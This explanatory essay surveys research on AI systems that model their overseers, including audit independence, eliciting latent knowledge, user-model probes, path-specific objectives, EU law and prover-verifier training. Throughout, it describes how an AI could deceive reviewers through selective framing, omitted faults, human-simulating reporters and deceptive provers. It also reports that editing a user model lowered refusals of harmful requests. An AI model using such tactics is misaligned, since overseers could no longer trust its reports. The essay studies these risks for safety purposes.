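Their main example is a powerful AI that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its developers aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on made-up cities, including some very odd ones. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and statistics. The developers must then decide whether to let the AI plan the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant think that trust in an audit of an AI-designed transit network should depend on whether the AI models people. What people want from the network differs from what they will approve after a limited look at the plans. A system that can predict their approval can make it more likely by improving the design or by making it look better. Auditors can't tell which the system has done, because they use the same judgement it has learned to predict. If the system doesn't model people, a design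 that looks good is more likely to be good.

Suppose half of a system's designs are good. If the system knows nothing about the auditors, perhaps 80% of its good designs and 10% of its bad ones pass the audit, so a design that passes has an 89% chance of being good. If the system models the auditors, it can tailor its designs to appeal to them, and perhaps 95% of the good designs and 70% of the bad ones pass. A design that passes then has only a 58% chance of being good, even though the auditors are just as careful.

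Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence and compare it to preparing for an exam by studying past papers. As the student's score rises, it becomes weaker evidence of whether they know the subject.

Even if a system has no model of humans, developers who reject designs that look wrong, adjust the system and try again will gradually select for systems that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when people audit a design, whereas a system that models the auditors can use that model throughout its search for a design.

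### How close modelling is to manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that developers may make mistakes and build something slightly different from what they intended, so they would want every design close to the intended one to be safe too. A programming error that reverses a puzzle-solving system's objective will make it bad at puzzles, but the same error in a system that knows what people care about may make it work against them. This is why Kumar and Garrabrant call modelling and manipulating people "very close" in the space of possible designs. The robot planner DUBIOUS is a literal example, since the sign of one number determines whether it informs or misleads an observer.

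Garrabrant later explained the closeness differently in a 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He said he was mainly concerned with how hard it is to tell the two apart by looking inside a system. He thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might be able to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a highly capable system models people to help them or to manipulate them.

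This argument is stronger than the one about programming errors. Although many systems model people harmlessly, the argument goes, all such modelling should be banned because inspectors might be able to enforce a total ban. But this assumes that inspectors can recognise a model of a person, which is also unproven.

### What such a system could do

Kumar and Garrabrant concede several difficulties, including that a system that knows nothing about people may not be very useful to them. Even if it could prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom, people would still have to work out how to use that ability to create a better future.

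A system can also learn about people from its task. A transit network is for people, so it is hard to specify one without describing them, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of its designer. People usually forget to mention some of what they care about when they specify a task, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill in the gaps without modelling those people. Developers may also want to automate some human abilities, which would be hard to copy without copying information about human preferences.

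In the mail program example, the instruction to make threads open faster leaves out the requirement that deleted messages stay deleted. An agent with some idea of what customers expect could infer that requirement, but an agent without one might produce the fault that the reviewer overlooks. Leaving models of humans out of the system could therefore lead to more flawed plans, even though it makes each approval better evidence that a plan is good. With the invented transit figures, an approved design from the system without a model of its auditors would remain the safer choice unless fewer than about 15% of its designs were good. At a rate that low, however, the city would wait a long time for a good design.

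Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should decide early whether to give a system a very good model of people or none, because a poor model may be worse than either.

### What oversight teaches a system

Shah agreed that modelling people brings a system closer to manipulating them, and he would rather see AI applied to physics and engineering than to sales and marketing. His main objection was that a ban on human models would also remove a safeguard.

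Overseers can judge how a system reached its results as well as the results themselves. To do well on feedback about its reasoning, a system has to learn what people regard as good reasoning, which teaches it about people. Developers who want to keep that knowledge out of the system would have to stop giving this feedback, but the system might then reach its results by reasoning that no overseer would have accepted.

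Shah initially thought that a system's task largely determines how much it learns about people, whatever feedback it gets. During the discussion he conceded that feedback on reasoning also makes a difference. Using made-up numbers, he suggested that such feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, but add only about 1% in a marketing system, which would already contain a lot of it. Overseeing a system's reasoning therefore conflicts most with keeping it ignorant of people in fields like physics, where that ignorance is easiest to achieve.

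Garrabrant replied that the two approaches carry different risks. A system built without models of humans may learn strange ways of reasoning because nobody guides it, while a system with human overseers may learn to fool them. He did not claim to know which risk was worse, and he wanted researchers to study both approaches because neither satisfied him. Both men thought the approach without human models was unlikely to work, but Shah guessed that oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

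Their disagreement depends mostly on how much overseers can detect. If feedback and inspection reliably expose manipulation, it is reasonable to let a system learn about people in order to use them. If they don't, the feedback teaches the system how to avoid detection. The experiments by Wen and colleagues partly support each side. Training on a flawed stand-in for human approval led people to accept more wrong answers, as Garrabrant would fear, but a model rewarded only for correct results gave unconvincing arguments.

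Shah also thought the comparison would change as systems became more capable. He mostly accepted that a physics system somewhat smarter than people would be safer if it knew little about them, since it could hardly plan a successful betrayal. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources, and would then have a reason to study the people who control those resources. It could learn about them quickly, and nobody would have trained it to be cooperative. Garrabrant agreed that avoiding models of humans could only postpone the problem.

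### A system confined to science

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, described a narrower version in 2020 under the name STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else.

Systems built this way can clearly do some useful science. Shah cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is less clear whether the method could produce a system that reasons well about science in general. Shah expected that learning general reasoning from people would be much easier than discovering it from scratch.

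Even a system that never thinks about people could build another system that does, so the developers would have to check whatever it builds as well. A system with no knowledge of humans might also reason about agents in general, conclude that some agent controls its inputs, and look for ways to influence that agent. Garrabrant considered this general reasoning dangerous, though less so than knowledge of actual people.

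Hubinger's own main concern was that a STEM system, once built, might make dangerous AI easier to build without making it easier to control. The system could bring large economic benefits and cures for major diseases, but it couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe for people, because that would require thinking about people. He suggested directing it towards technologies that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but was unsure whether this would work.

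Science also has ways to check results regardless of how convincing they look. A computer can verify a formal proof and a laboratory can measure a protein, so an overseer in these fields can often do without an explanation. She needs one much more for something like the transit network, which involves people from the start and which nobody can fully test before it is built.

### Answering as a person would

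Another narrow version is meant to stop a system from answering questions with what people would believe instead of what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's defences. For each possible plan, it predicts what the security camera will show, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it.

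To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that someone will tamper with the camera. So the developers add a *reporter*, a part of the system that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it still answers truthfully in harder ones.

Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* finds what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that. They agree whenever people can see what is happening. If the diamond is gone but the video still shows it in place, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the people labelling the training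 cases make any mistakes, training favours the simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes.

The human simulator wrongly uses a model of the user to choose its answers. If the mail reviewer asks whether deleted messages could come back, it predicts that she would say no after seeing the test results, so it tells her no. It can do this without seeking her approval. Follow-up questions wouldn't help her, because it would answer them the same way.

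Giving people better tools and more knowledge would let them label harder cases, but a reporter could learn to simulate the better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered ways to penalise some property that only the simulator should have:

| The training penalises a reporter that | Why this should favour the translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
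| Is complex | It needs only a dictionary between the AI's concepts and human ones, not a whole model of a person | If the AI's concepts are numerous and alien enough, the dictionary is longer than the model |
| Uses a lot of computation | It can look up what the AI has already worked out | Imitating a person may take less work than searching a vast set of alien concepts |
| Relies on the last steps of the AI's prediction | The AI works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | The AI may know that the camera will fool people before it knows whether the thief will act |
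| Would also work with many other AIs | A dictionary fits only one AI, while a simulator needs only the video | The simulator can check which AI it is reading and give nonsense answers for any other |
| Gives inconsistent answers across similar cases | The truth is consistent, while a simulator reports tampering only where people could notice it | The simulator can learn to satisfy whatever checks for consistency people apply |

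These failures are theoretical, and the researchers ran no experiments. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method once they could describe a conceivable AI on which it might produce the simulator. They did not claim that such an AI was likely. They also did not fully rule out the penalties on computation and inconsistency, because a clever choice of training cases might still make honesty the least penalized strategy.

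Early the next year, their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held a contest for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to *ELK prize results*. Some proposals tried to penalise the model of the person directly. A human simulator must contain something like a description of how people think, so another AI should be able to reuse it to predict people's behaviour. Training could then penalise any reporter that helped another AI make these predictions.

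The counterexample is a simulator that scrambles its model of people so thoroughly that nothing else can use it. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the AI's concepts, even a scrambled simulator may be simpler than an honest translator, so training could still produce the simulator. An inspector who found no usable model of people would not know whether she had an honest translator or a scrambled simulator.

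Other contestants proposed compressing the reporter's input, keeping enough information to answer questions but not enough to work out what a person would believe. But an efficient way to compress it may be to predict the person's picture of the world and discard everything that would mean nothing to her. The Alignment Research Center was not sure that this kind of compression is computationally possible, and acknowledged that the proposal makes dishonest reporting harder.

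### Hiding people from the system

A reporter that knew nothing about people could not simulate them. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (June 2021), Christiano considered having developers withhold facts about people, or details of the training process, so that predicting human answers would be harder than answering truthfully. He raised the idea mainly to explain why he would not pursue it.

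A system with no information about people could not reuse an existing model of them. But any realistic environment contains things people made, and these reveal how people think and which concepts come naturally to them. Even if developers hid this information, the system could still learn about people from the training itself. To train a reporter, developers must show it many questions with the answers people gave, and Christiano thought these alone would be enough to infer how people see the world.

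He was also uneasy about safety methods that depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. Security engineers make a similar complaint about locks that are safe only while nobody knows how they work. He preferred methods that would still work if the AI understood both people and its own training. He mentioned possibly involving other AI systems in the training, so that the process becomes too complex for the system to predict, however much it knows about it.

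### Systems trained on human text

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Developers of the leading systems have since trained them on enormous amounts of human writing, and have usually refined them further using human judgements of their answers.

Such a system has learned a great deal about people before it interacts with any particular overseer, and withholding her profile would remove very little of this knowledge. In the persuasion experiments, models shifted opinions almost as much without personal information as with it, which suggests how much they can do with general knowledge alone.

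Filtering the training data would be more thorough. A developer can at least try to exclude a well-defined subject, such as the synthesis of a particular nerve agent, by removing the documents that discuss it, but knowledge of people is spread across novels, forum arguments and manuals that warn of common mistakes. Training the mail agent only on code wouldn't exclude this knowledge either, because programmers write comments for confused colleagues and keep records of faulty changes that passed review and later had to be undone. Those records are nearly a list of what reviewers miss.

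Whichever method the developer chose, she would have to check whether it had worked, because a system that no longer answers questions about people may still use information about them. One suggestion in the discussion below Christiano's post is to train the system against an adversary that tries to extract the forbidden facts from its internal activity. This works for a secret key, because the developer can generate a new key that the adversary has never seen. But the adversary may already have information about people, or may learn it during the test, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the information came from the system. If the developer limits the adversary's knowledge and computing power to prevent this, the system may be able to hide the information from it.

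Even if the filtering worked, the agent would start learning about people again on its first day, because every change its reviewer rejects and every question she asks is evidence about her. Preventing this would require keeping the agent from ever learning from the people it works for.

A ban on human models therefore looks impractical for general-purpose language models, but it is far more realistic for specialised systems that learn from simulations, measurements or formal problems. A developer could, for example, train a program to decide when stored mail threads should expire, using only simulated servers and automatic tests. The reviewer's approval would then be fairly independent evidence about the design, as Kumar and Garrabrant want, provided she could understand it.

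### Explaining without knowing the listener

A system without a user model can't tell which explanation its overseer will understand. Model reconciliation requires an estimate of what the overseer believes, and agentic interpretability depends on one even more directly. Without a user model, a system can give everyone the same explanation or give them all the information it has.

The mail agent's raw log line and its plain description report the same fault, so an agent that knows nothing about the reviewer has no reason to prefer one to the other. Suppose such an agent submits 100 plans, half of them flawed. It reports the passing tests for every plan and tosses a coin to decide whether to report each fault as a log line or a plain description. By the earlier figures, the reviewer approves a plan when she sees the tests alone or the tests with a log line, and rejects it when she reads the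 plain description. She therefore approves all 50 sound plans and, on average, 25 of the 50 flawed ones.

| Agent | Flawed plans she approves | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a user model | 0 of 50 | 100 points |
| No user model | 25 of 50 | 50 points |
| Exploiting, with a user model | 50 of 50 | 0 points |

In this example, an agent without a user model is very unlikely to produce either the worst outcome or the best one. Whether that is better overall depends on how likely the agent is to be an exploiter. With these figures, the reviewer would do better on average if the agent had a user model, as long as the chance of it being an exploiter was below one half. But if a single flawed plan could be disastrous, letting half of them through would be unacceptable in any case, and the developers would need a check that does not depend on her understanding.

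The coin toss is also a generous assumption. A system that has learned only from servers and tests would probably report faults the way servers record them. If it used the log line nine times out of ten, she would approve 45 of the 50 flawed plans, and her discrimination would drop to 10 points even though nobody had tried to mislead her.

A person could supply the model of the user that the system lacks. A colleague who knows servers could read the log and tell the reviewer that deleted messages may come back. He knows what she understands, and he had no part in designing the plan, so the audit would remain independent. But this takes an expert's time for every plan, and it works only while some expert can still follow what the system has produced.

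## Limiting what a user model may be used for

Developers could let the agent keep its own model of the reviewer but restrict how the agent uses it, instead of having a colleague translate the logs. One reason for restrictions, given in the forum post *Language Models Model Us*, is that sustained deception depends on a good model of the listener's beliefs.

### Showing people what the AI believes about them

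In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed people what a chatbot's language model had inferred about them and let them change it. The researchers trained linear probes on the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an openly available model, to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. "Reading" probes used the model's activity after a prompt that asked about the user. "Control" probes were trained on its activity at the end of the user's message, and the researchers used them to change what the model inferred. In a user study, participants appreciated seeing these inferences, which gave them a greater sense of control and helped them notice biased answers.

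The probes were very accurate, which seemed to show that the model builds a picture of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared them with a classifier that used no language model at all and saw only which words and letter sequences appeared in the conversation:

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% |
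| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The reading probes did about as well as a classifier trained on the conversations' wording, and the control probes did slightly worse. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations while playing users with assigned attributes, and the simulated users' lines revealed those attributes. Some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the lines. When Garg trained the classifier on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on the Llama-2-Chat ones, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

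This shows that a probe's accuracy can't settle whether the model has a picture of its user, because the probe may pick up traces of the user's wording that the model never uses to draw conclusions about her. Garg acknowledges that it doesn't show the model has no such picture. Changing the represented attribute and checking whether the answers change is a better test than accuracy. The difference matters for a dashboard, because one that only classifies a reviewer's words would not show her how the AI will treat her.

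None of these four attributes is an evaluator weakness either, so displaying them would not show a reviewer what the agent expects her to miss.

### Beliefs about trust, stress and misconceptions

Some newer work extracts a model's beliefs about user traits that matter more to oversight. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 attributes, including how much the user trusts AI, how well she tolerates its errors, how sophisticated her reasoning is, what kind of evidence she prefers and whether she is stressed. A model could use any of these to exploit her.

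A model first reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The method treats the probabilities the model gives to the answers as its beliefs, whether or not they are true. One copy of the model then reads the conversation, and a filter compresses its internal activity into 128 numbers. A second copy gets those numbers instead of the conversation, and a second filter adds them to that copy's internal activity. Training adjusts the two filters until the second copy gives the same answers about the user as the model that read the conversation.

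The researchers can then edit the numbers. To make the model represent a sceptical user as trusting, they add the average difference between the numbers for users it classifies as trusting and those for users it classifies as sceptical. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits changed the model's answer about the user 78% of the time. The same kind of edit to the model's full internal activity worked 21% of the time, and random edits worked 13% of the time. In two other small models, the method outperformed editing the full activity by 13 and 23 percentage points.

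Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained on artificial messages in which the user gives an explicit cue about an attribute. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on the 128 numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68. A dashboard developed on artificial profiles could therefore be badly wrong about a real reviewer.

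The edits were not very precise. Changing one belief in Llama-3.1-8B also changed its answers about the other twelve attributes 37% of the time on average. The models represented four of the attributes almost identically, so shifting a model's belief about a user from sceptical to trusting also shifted it from hostile to conversational, from intolerant of errors to tolerant, and from adversarial to benign. A reviewer who told the agent to treat her as more sceptical might therefore lead it to treat her as an adversary, though the researchers did not test this.

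An editable user model is also a security risk. When researchers edited Llama-3.1-8B's user model to represent the user as well-meaning, its refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Such edits require access to the model's internals, which a reviewer wouldn't normally have. But a dashboard would give her some of that access, so its designers would have to decide which parts of the user model she may edit.

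The method is also vulnerable to a deceptive model. The researchers train their tool on the model's own answers about the user, so if the model concealed what it had inferred about her, the tool would learn from false answers.

General traits such as trust and stress don't show which particular mistake a person would miss. Kamdar (2025) set up a more specific test using common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. GPT-5-mini played users who believed a claim, rejected it or were unsure. The conversations also wandered off topic, to test whether the model being studied kept track of the user's belief. One probe predicts whether the claim is true, and another predicts what the user believes. If the two disagree, the model may represent the user's belief as false.

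Developers could use a pair of probes like this on the mail agent. If one showed that deleted messages can come back and the other that the reviewer thinks they can't, the developers could check whether the agent's explanation corrects her. But they can train these probes only if they have already thought of the question, and they may not have considered what a stored copy does after a deletion.

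Tools that answer open-ended questions about a model might help with this. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, one component compresses a model's internal activity into a short list of concepts, and another uses the list to answer questions in plain language. The system could accurately report what a model had inferred about its user and detect hints that researchers had secretly given the model. An auditor could try asking such a tool what the agent expects the reviewer to overlook, though that is much harder to answer than a question about the user's attributes.

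A simpler method is to ask the model what it assumes about the user. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) does this, and suggests that sycophancy arises when those assumptions don't match what the user wants. Using probes trained on the stated assumptions, the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity and made it less sycophantic. The mail agent may assume that the reviewer wants reassurance when she wants to find faults, and correcting that assumption could improve its explanations.

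A written profile would be easiest for the overseer to check, but it may leave out what matters most. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) describes a test in which three language models summarised what a simulated student knew from 50 questions and answers. All three correctly described the skills the student had mastered, but two missed all four of the student's misconceptions and the third identified only one.

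### What a correction would change

Suppose the mail agent wrongly believes that the reviewer maintains the storage code, and she corrects this on a dashboard. An honest agent will now explain the storage fault in plain words, while an exploitative one will learn that it can safely leave the fault out. The correction makes the user model more accurate, which helps either agent.

She also can't correct what she doesn't know about herself. She may sincerely deny that she stops reading after the first paragraph or that long lists of passing tests reassure her. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who claimed to know more about a headline were slightly easier to mislead. Some corrections would therefore make the user model less accurate.

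Editing the agent's user model could be more useful to an auditor than to the reviewer. The auditor could give the agent the same plan twice, changing only whether it believes the reviewer understands servers. This applies the matched-message test used on sales assistants inside the model, so the auditor doesn't have to write a second message that might sound unnatural.

As with matched messages, a difference might only mean that the agent underestimates novices. The auditor could check how the agent handles equally technical facts that favour the plan. If it explains those to the novice, difficulty isn't the reason for the difference. But if edits spill over into other beliefs as often as Holmov and colleagues found, the auditor couldn't be sure which belief had caused it.

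### One component decides, another explains

Developers could also keep the user model away from the component that makes decisions. This component, the decider, would design the mail change and write down the facts about it without any information about the reviewer. A second component, the explainer, would have access to the user model but could only choose how to present those facts.

The decider could still have a lot of information about customers. It needs to take into account that people expect deleted messages to stay deleted, but it doesn't need information about which files the reviewer opens. Limiting the information this way avoids some of the drawbacks of removing human models altogether.

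Developers already build systems with similar parts. *Towards Conversational Development Environments* (2025) describes a system for helping people specify what software should do. One AI agent estimates the user's expertise from her messages, and another uses the estimate to tailor its response. The first agent looks for language cues such as references to earlier experience and the use of metaphors.

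If the separation works, the decider can't favor a plan for having faults that the reviewer tends to miss. The explainer can't invent a reason for the plan either, because a program or a colleague could check each of the explainer's statements against the decider's list. A similar rule kept the rescue robot's explanations honest by allowing it to use only facts from its own model.

The explainer can still choose what to leave out. Suppose the decider lists twelve facts, one of which is the fault, and the reviewer has time for three. Of the 220 ways to choose three facts, 165 omit the fault, so an explainer that chose at random would leave it out three quarters of the time. An exploiter would leave it out every time, even though everything it said would match the list.

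The decider could require the explainer to include certain facts, such as any that would make a competent engineer reject the plan. It can do this without knowing the reviewer, but it would overlook facts that matter only because of something she believes. The explainer could also include a required fact in a way she might miss or not understand, such as in a raw log line or in the last paragraph. To rule this out, someone other than the explainer has to check that she understood the required facts.

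Separating the model that infers a user's beliefs from the chatbot that answers the user does little to ensure that those inferences are used to help. In an experiment with programming novices for *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), researchers gave one language model the solution to a task and had it infer what the user believed and had got wrong. It passed these inferences to one of two chatbots. One was designed to endorse the user's misconceptions and answer inaccurately, and the other to do the reverse. Both received the same kind of user model from the same source, and only their instructions made one helpful and the other harmful.

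The study also shows how information can leak between components. The chatbots were not supposed to see the solutions, but the list of misconceptions could contain hints about them. In the mail system, information about the reviewer could leak to the decider. If she rejects a plan and explains why, the decider has to see her objection to improve the plan, and the objection shows what she checks.

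A decider that keeps trying can benefit even from rejections that give no reasons. In the opening example, the reviewer accepted 30% of wrong changes when she had no explanations. If the decider sent her five different flawed versions and her verdicts were independent, the chance of her accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Training the decider on her approvals would create the same problem more gradually. So the separation has to keep her approvals out of the decider's training, as well as keeping the profile from it, and the developers need another way to tell the decider which plans are good.

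### No credit for changing a mind

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing what the system gets credit for. They focus on parts of the world they call *delicate*, such as political beliefs. Designers find it hard to say what these should be like, and deliberate interference can easily make them worse. A system that recommends articles can earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable, but few designers would want to write down which tastes people ought to have. The researchers would rather remove the system's reason to change people's tastes at all.

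Researchers use causal diagrams to look for incentives to manipulate. In a recommender's diagram, one path runs from the recommendation straight to the click. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's later tastes, and from there to later clicks. This second path gives the recommender an incentive to control the user's tastes.

A *path-specific objective* ignores that path when it calculates the reward:

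score of action *a* = reward if the system does *a*, but the delicate part stays as it would have been under a default action

The designers have to choose the default and estimate what would have happened under it. They can simulate a policy they trust, apply a rule for how people's tastes normally change, or assume that tastes stay as they are now.

The researchers illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way.

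In a simulation where users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. The objectives did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

For explanations, the method removes too much, including the agent's incentive to inform the reviewer. The mail agent's statement can affect its reward only by changing what the reviewer believes and so whether she approves. If her belief is held at 50%, she rejects the flawed plan whichever of the three statements the agent makes, and its reward is always zero. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the plain description of the fault to the log line. If writing a statement carries any penalty, the agent does best to say nothing.

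Designers could apply the objective more narrowly by treating as delicate only the reviewer's trust in the AI and the confidence she requires before approving. Suppose flattery would lower the confidence she requires from 55% to 45%. The agent would calculate its reward as if she still required 55%, so flattery would not increase its reward, but changing what she believes about the plan still could. But telling her "all tests passed" would still work, because it raises her belief to 60% without changing her trust or the confidence she requires.

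Path-specific objectives also allow a system to exploit weaknesses people already have. If the person in the ice-cream example falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a strength, since the agent adapts to events it didn't cause, but in oversight it is a serious gap. An agent rewarded for approvals would gain nothing by making the reviewer worse at reading logs, but because she already can't read them, it could still choose a plan whose faults appear only in the logs.

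The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. The researchers suggest that political preferences may be stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. A reviewer's belief about a plan she has just seen is much less stable. In the earlier example of an agent with no user model, she approved half of the flawed plans simply because the agent chose at random how to describe their faults.

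In practice, designers also have to observe or estimate what people believe. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't show how much of an effect runs along one path, though designers can calculate it in a simulation. Someone also has to make the ethical decision about what counts as delicate.

An overseer's beliefs about a plan should be true, so designers could instead reward an agent for making those beliefs more accurate, at least when the designers already know the plan's faults.

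### Two European bans

Laws can forbid manipulation without specifying how a system should work. The European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds since February 2025. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

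The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably doesn't protect the mail reviewer. It covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. She is tired and doesn't understand shared server memory, and on any ordinary reading neither weakness fits that list. Nearly every evaluator weakness discussed so far falls outside it too, although the ban might cover an agent that played on an overseer's fear of losing a job she badly needs.

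The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques doesn't depend on who the person is, so it could cover an AI's overseer. It applies to techniques with either "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, so it could also apply to an agent that picked up an overseer's weakness without anyone intending it to.

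Such a case would still be hard to win. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that a ban applies only if all its conditions are met. A court would have to decide whether a true statement about passing tests is a deceptive technique when the agent leaves out a fault, and whether a habit that came from training can be "purposefully" manipulative. It would also have to find that significant harm was likely. The occasional return of a deleted message may not be enough, but that condition would be much easier to meet if the agent left out a fault in software that calculates drug doses.

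National authorities monitor compliance and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Pingen (2025). But an authority would first have to learn of the violation. The reviewer doesn't know that the agent left anything out, so she has no reason to complain. Her employer is better placed to discover the omission, because it can look up what the agent told her when deleted messages start coming back. To show deception rather than poor testing, the employer would also need evidence that the agent knew about the fault.

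### Developers' own rules

AI companies' rules for their models fit this case better in some respects. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models prohibits them from using techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It also prohibits deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. That rule describes "all tests passed" well, and it doesn't require the person to belong to a vulnerable group. But it covers only deliberate false impressions, so it is less clear whether it applies to an agent that has adapted to a reviewer's weakness without meaning to.

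The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, said that a model must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. It was unusually direct about omission, listing concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis among the ways of doing so. The rule could cover the mail agent if it learned in training to seek approval, since one could call that its own agenda. The rule fits less well if the agent's operator told it to get the change approved by Friday.

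In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Reaching the threshold is supposed to trigger further safety measures. A model could regularly mislead the people who check its work and still stay below it.

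All three companies can look for breaches by inspecting a model's internals and training records, which outsiders can't do. Probes might help them search large numbers of conversations. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained probes to detect where in a conversation someone is being persuaded and what strategy the persuader is using. On the researchers' own synthetic conversations, the probes perfectly separated successful from unsuccessful persuasion by the second-to-last turn. On other data, they did best in the middle of the conversation.

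But a probe for persuasion would also react when the agent honestly convinced the reviewer that a sound plan was sound. To distinguish this from deception, the developer would have to know whether the plan had a fault and whether the agent had found it. The reviewer's employer usually holds the plan and the agent's test records, and may not be willing to share them with the developer.

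## Training explanations to be checked

Developers could change how an AI is trained to explain its work, rather than only applying rules and probes after it has learned its habits. An agent trained on approval alone gets the same reward for hiding a fault as for avoiding one, so researchers have looked for training methods in which an agent that hides a fault is likely to lose its reward. In prover-verifier training, a weaker AI checks the agent's work and learns from the wrong solutions that fooled it. In debate, a rival AI is rewarded for persuading the judge that the work is wrong.

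### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its work harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking less optimised ones.

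The researchers' alternative pairs the model, which they call the *prover*, with a much smaller *verifier* that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The researchers want the pair to have two properties, though in practice training can only approximate them. *Completeness* means that the prover solves the problems correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a deceptive prover of the same kind could write.

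The training runs in rounds:

1. The prover writes several solutions to problems with known answers. Some are wrong by accident.
2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover practises on a separate set of problems. Each time, it gets either a helpful role, in which it should write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, or a deceptive role, in which it should write a wrong one that the verifier accepts.
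4. The researchers add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training examples, and the next round begins.

Both models go back to their original state at the start of each round, so only the verifier's training examples carry over. The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score is above the average for its other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the deceptive role |
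|---|---|---|
| Correct, score above average | + the margin | − the margin |
| Wrong, score above average | − the margin | + the margin |
| Score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

If the average score is 1 and a wrong solution scores 3, the prover gains 2 in the deceptive role and loses 2 in the helpful role. The flat penalty in the last row pushes the prover to be convincing in either role. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first (or incorrectness, for the deceptive role), but it worked less well. They suspect the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

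In later rounds, the deceptive prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Its mistakes also changed, from several obvious ones per solution to a single subtle one.

To find out whether people benefited too, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected about 16,000 judgements. Half the solutions were wrong. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, so the training had made the model better at maths without making its work harder to check.

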